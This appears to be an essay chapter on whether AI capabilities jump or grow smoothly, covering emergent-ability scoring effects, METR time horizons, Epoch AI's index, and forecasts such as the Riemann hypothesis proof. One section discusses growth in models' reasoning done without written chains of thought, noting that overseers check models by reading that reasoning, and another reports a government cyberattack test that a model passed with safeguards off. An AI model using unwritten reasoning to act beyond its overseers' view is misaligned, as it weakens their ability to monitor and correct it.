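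### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Some abilities of language models seemed to appear without warning as developers made the models larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They said nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

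Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Many tests give credit only if every step is right. On such a test, a model that gets each of 50 independent steps right with probability q completes the task with probability q⁵⁰, which is about 0.5 per cent when q is 0.90 and about 60 per cent when q is 0.99. The table shows what happens if the error rate on each step halves every year.

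| Year | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 95% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 86% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that the model acquired the ability in the second and third years. A short test makes this mistake more likely. With 100 tasks, the year 0 model has about a 60 per cent chance of solving none, so researchers could easily conclude that it lacked the ability entirely.

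Any pass mark can have this effect, even on a task without separate steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark (a standard test) that reports only how often a hidden score exceeds a fixed level. If the hidden scores follow a bell curve whose average starts three standard deviations below the pass mark and rises by one standard deviation a year, the share of passes goes from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16, 50 and 84 per cent over four years. The book recommends checks before calling an ability emergent, such as using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, and varying the wording of the prompts.

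Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, and found no emergent abilities under most of its scoring methods. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, objects that they set a very strict standard for counting an ability as emergent. It also rejects their claim that the alleged abilities "evaporate" when researchers change the scoring method.

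Smooth progress on a hidden score is of little use to someone who needs the whole task done. A program with one fatal error may not run, and a proof with a gap does not establish its conclusion. The last column of the table is the one that matters to that person, and the middle column is useful mainly as a warning.

Later research suggests that scoring explains some of the leaps but not all. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal workings. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. These findings are good reasons to reject the view that every leap is an illusion. However,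 some of these changes happen during the training of a single model, and the one in the 2025 paper happened in a small model. A developer could release a series of models that each changed suddenly during training and still see steady improvement from one release to the next.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a definition from Du and colleagues that avoids part of the dispute. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power. On this definition, emergence is an ordinary threshold effect. A forecaster who knew the critical loss could predict when an ability would appear, but researchers usually learn the critical loss from models that have already passed it.

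### The length of tasks AI can complete

One test question says little about AI as a whole, so researchers also follow broad measures over several years. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gives AI systems more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the human time, t:

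chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person does.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 but only 131 days since 2023. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives similar doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, even though developers had carried out several training runs much larger than any before.

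Even the steps that impressed specialists were small by historical standards. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with a horizon of about twelve hours. At the trend rate of one doubling every 131 days, that gain would have taken about five and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was roughly three months ahead of the trend.

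AI Impacts' ten-year standard is almost impossible to meet on this measure, as it is for the cost of transistors. Ten years at 131 days per doubling is 28 doublings, so a model released right after Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of more than a hundred thousand years to be that far ahead.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At a slower rate of one doubling every 131 days, that length would have grown from five hours to 40 by late December 2026. GPT-6 Astra was already out in October, a few months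 ahead of that trend. This looks like slightly faster exponential growth, with no clear break.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the update added longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but plausible errors could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

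The time-horizon scale may also create apparent jumps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A system that improved steadily would seem to advance very quickly through the shorter range.

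### A possible jump in unwritten reasoning

The clearest candidate for a recent jump is in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Researchers track this partly because they check what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. One group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the time horizon for tasks done without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same group estimates that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

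If that estimate is right, the model was roughly two to four years ahead of the forecast. The gains were especially large on puzzles and other tasks in which each step depends on the one before. But because GPT-6 Astra solved almost everything in the test, its horizon is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028. This is fairly good evidence of a jump, though it comes from one set of tasks and a single model, and later models could show that the gain was instead the start of a period of faster growth.

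### A change of growth rate in 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The size of a point is arbitrary, so linear growth on the index and exponential growth in task length could describe the same progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: this index, METR's horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a test of unusual programming problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted the later part. They found strong evidence of faster progress on three measures. A pair of straight lines described all three best, with one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning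 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the exact shape is uncertain.

Reasoning models brought both a jump in scores and faster growth. In later figures, Epoch AI finds that the best scores rose by 6 points a year among ordinary models and have risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that date, the trend line for reasoning models stood at about 137.3 and the line for ordinary models at about 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. That jump was small compared with those of AlexNet and the *Great Eastern*. Within eight months, the faster growth had widened the gap by more than the initial jump had.

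The change was hard to see at first but became clear quickly. The first reasoning models scored about 136 and 137, still just inside the range that Epoch AI's method gives for an ordinary model at that date. By December 2024 the next one, o1, had reached 142.7, well above the top of the range at about 139. A careful observer might have recognised the break after three months. (The ranges are reconstructions, however, and use some data from after the event.)

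There was no sign of faster progress on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on that kind of work. There were also few results from before the change, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use such checks to train models automatically, so progress may have sped up much less in other kinds of work.

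Since 2024 the best scores have stayed close to the new line:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Trend at that date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 158.6 | 158.2 | 155.4–162.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160.0–168.3 |

The newer models also fit the trend. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, a level the trend reaches in late September 2026. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 as well, just below the leaders. Judging by these scores alone, 2026 was another year of fast progress for AI, not an unusual one.

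### Signs of a further speed-up

One company's models may be improving faster than the best scores across the industry. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The 95 per cent range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

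Epoch AI's scores follow a similar pattern. The best score rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, then by about 18 points a year until June 2026, which is also 1.4 times as fast. But the October 2025 score was slightly below the trend, which exaggerates the difference, and Epoch AI still describes the whole period with one straight line.

A faster rate and a single jump can look similar over one year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and argued that it fits a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. Data from a few more models should help settle this, because the lead over the earlier trend will keep growing only if the rate has increased.

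METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic. If so, this would be an early case of AI speeding up its own development, the feedback that makes it unlike past technologies. Outsiders cannot check the guess properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

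### Smooth averages and sudden results

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the hardest of the simulated company networks the institute uses to test whether AI could carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but the developers' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model extra access at the start.

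Lee puts GPT-6 Astra only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index, or about three and a half months of progress. The network result went from no successes to success every time, which looks like a threshold effect, but the model of 50 independent steps does not explain it well. The error rate on each step would have to fall from 5.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent to raise the success rate from 5 per cent to 95 per cent, a very large improvement for so short a time.

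A better explanation may be that the same obstacle stopped the older model in every run. Once a model can overcome that obstacle, it does so nearly every time. METR found something like this with GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so the outcome depended much more on the task than on luck. A modest improvement can then turn consistent failure on one task into consistent success, while the average over a hundred tasks rises smoothly because models master them at different times.

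This helps explain why charts of AI progress look gradual while people who use AI often report sudden changes. Mantell and Stewart describe how, in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty. A company that needs AI for one particular task could see a similarly sudden change. Success on easier versions of a task may still give some warning. In April 2026 an earlier Claude model became the first to break into the institute's smaller and weakly defended test network, some months before any model solved the hardest one.

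The averages also depend on which tasks researchers include. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the index.

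*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. The company figures do not refute METR's trend, because they cover only a few months and the companies' tasks are messier than METR's. But they do mean that a jump or speed-up on benchmarks is not enough to establish one in AI's usefulness.

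### Forecasts that AI progress has tested

Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was only about two hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January 2026 forecast with a median of about 24 hours for the longest horizon by the end of the year, and a one in five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within weeks, and by November the best models were at about a working week, close to the top of Cotra's range. Cotra had started from the long-run trend and allowed only a little for faster growth, so the error came more from a change in the growth rate than from any single leap.

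Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on a more definite event, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the mark needed for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though both men had thought the result unlikely. If the forecasts are taken as 8 and 16 per cent, the result favours Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by two to one.

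The path to gold was closer to what Christiano expects of technology in general. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold that year, although they took up to three days on some problems. So a slightly worse version came a year before gold. Gold was a surprise and a threshold effect, but the score did not jump much in the final step. Someone can expect AI to reach a goal later than it does and still be right that progress toward the goal will be gradual.

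Another surprise came in November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute had named the conjecture one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

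In 2025 a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 per cent or more, and a quarter at 30 per cent or less. The answers do not include a chance for 2026, but if the chance was the same every year for fifteen years, 81 per cent by 2040 means about 10 per cent in the first year, and 30 per cent means about 2.3 per cent. Even the more confident experts would then have been surprised to see it so soon, and an expert who expected AI to keep improving would have put even less of the probability in the first year. If the yearly chance was constant, the outcome favours an 81 per cent forecast over a 30 per cent one by more than four to one, which is useful evidence but only one result.

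The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show whether AI's mathematical ability jumped. It raised the number of Millennium Prize Problems that AI had helped to solve from zero to one, and a proof is either complete or not, so even steady improvement would have looked sudden. GPT-6 Astra's record score of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics tests was only a few points above its general score, but that is weak evidence of how close Claude had been to a proof. No one had a measure of partial progress on the hypothesis, so the proof is consistent with either a real jump in ability or steady improvement that crossed a threshold. Either way, the proof surprised forecasters, and benchmark trends had not indicated when it would come.

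Such trends may be more useful for deciding when to revisit assumptions. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners do so once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two working weeks in early 2027. That horizon is for a 50 per cent success rate on well-specified tasks, so planners would also need to know how often the models succeed on ordinary projects.
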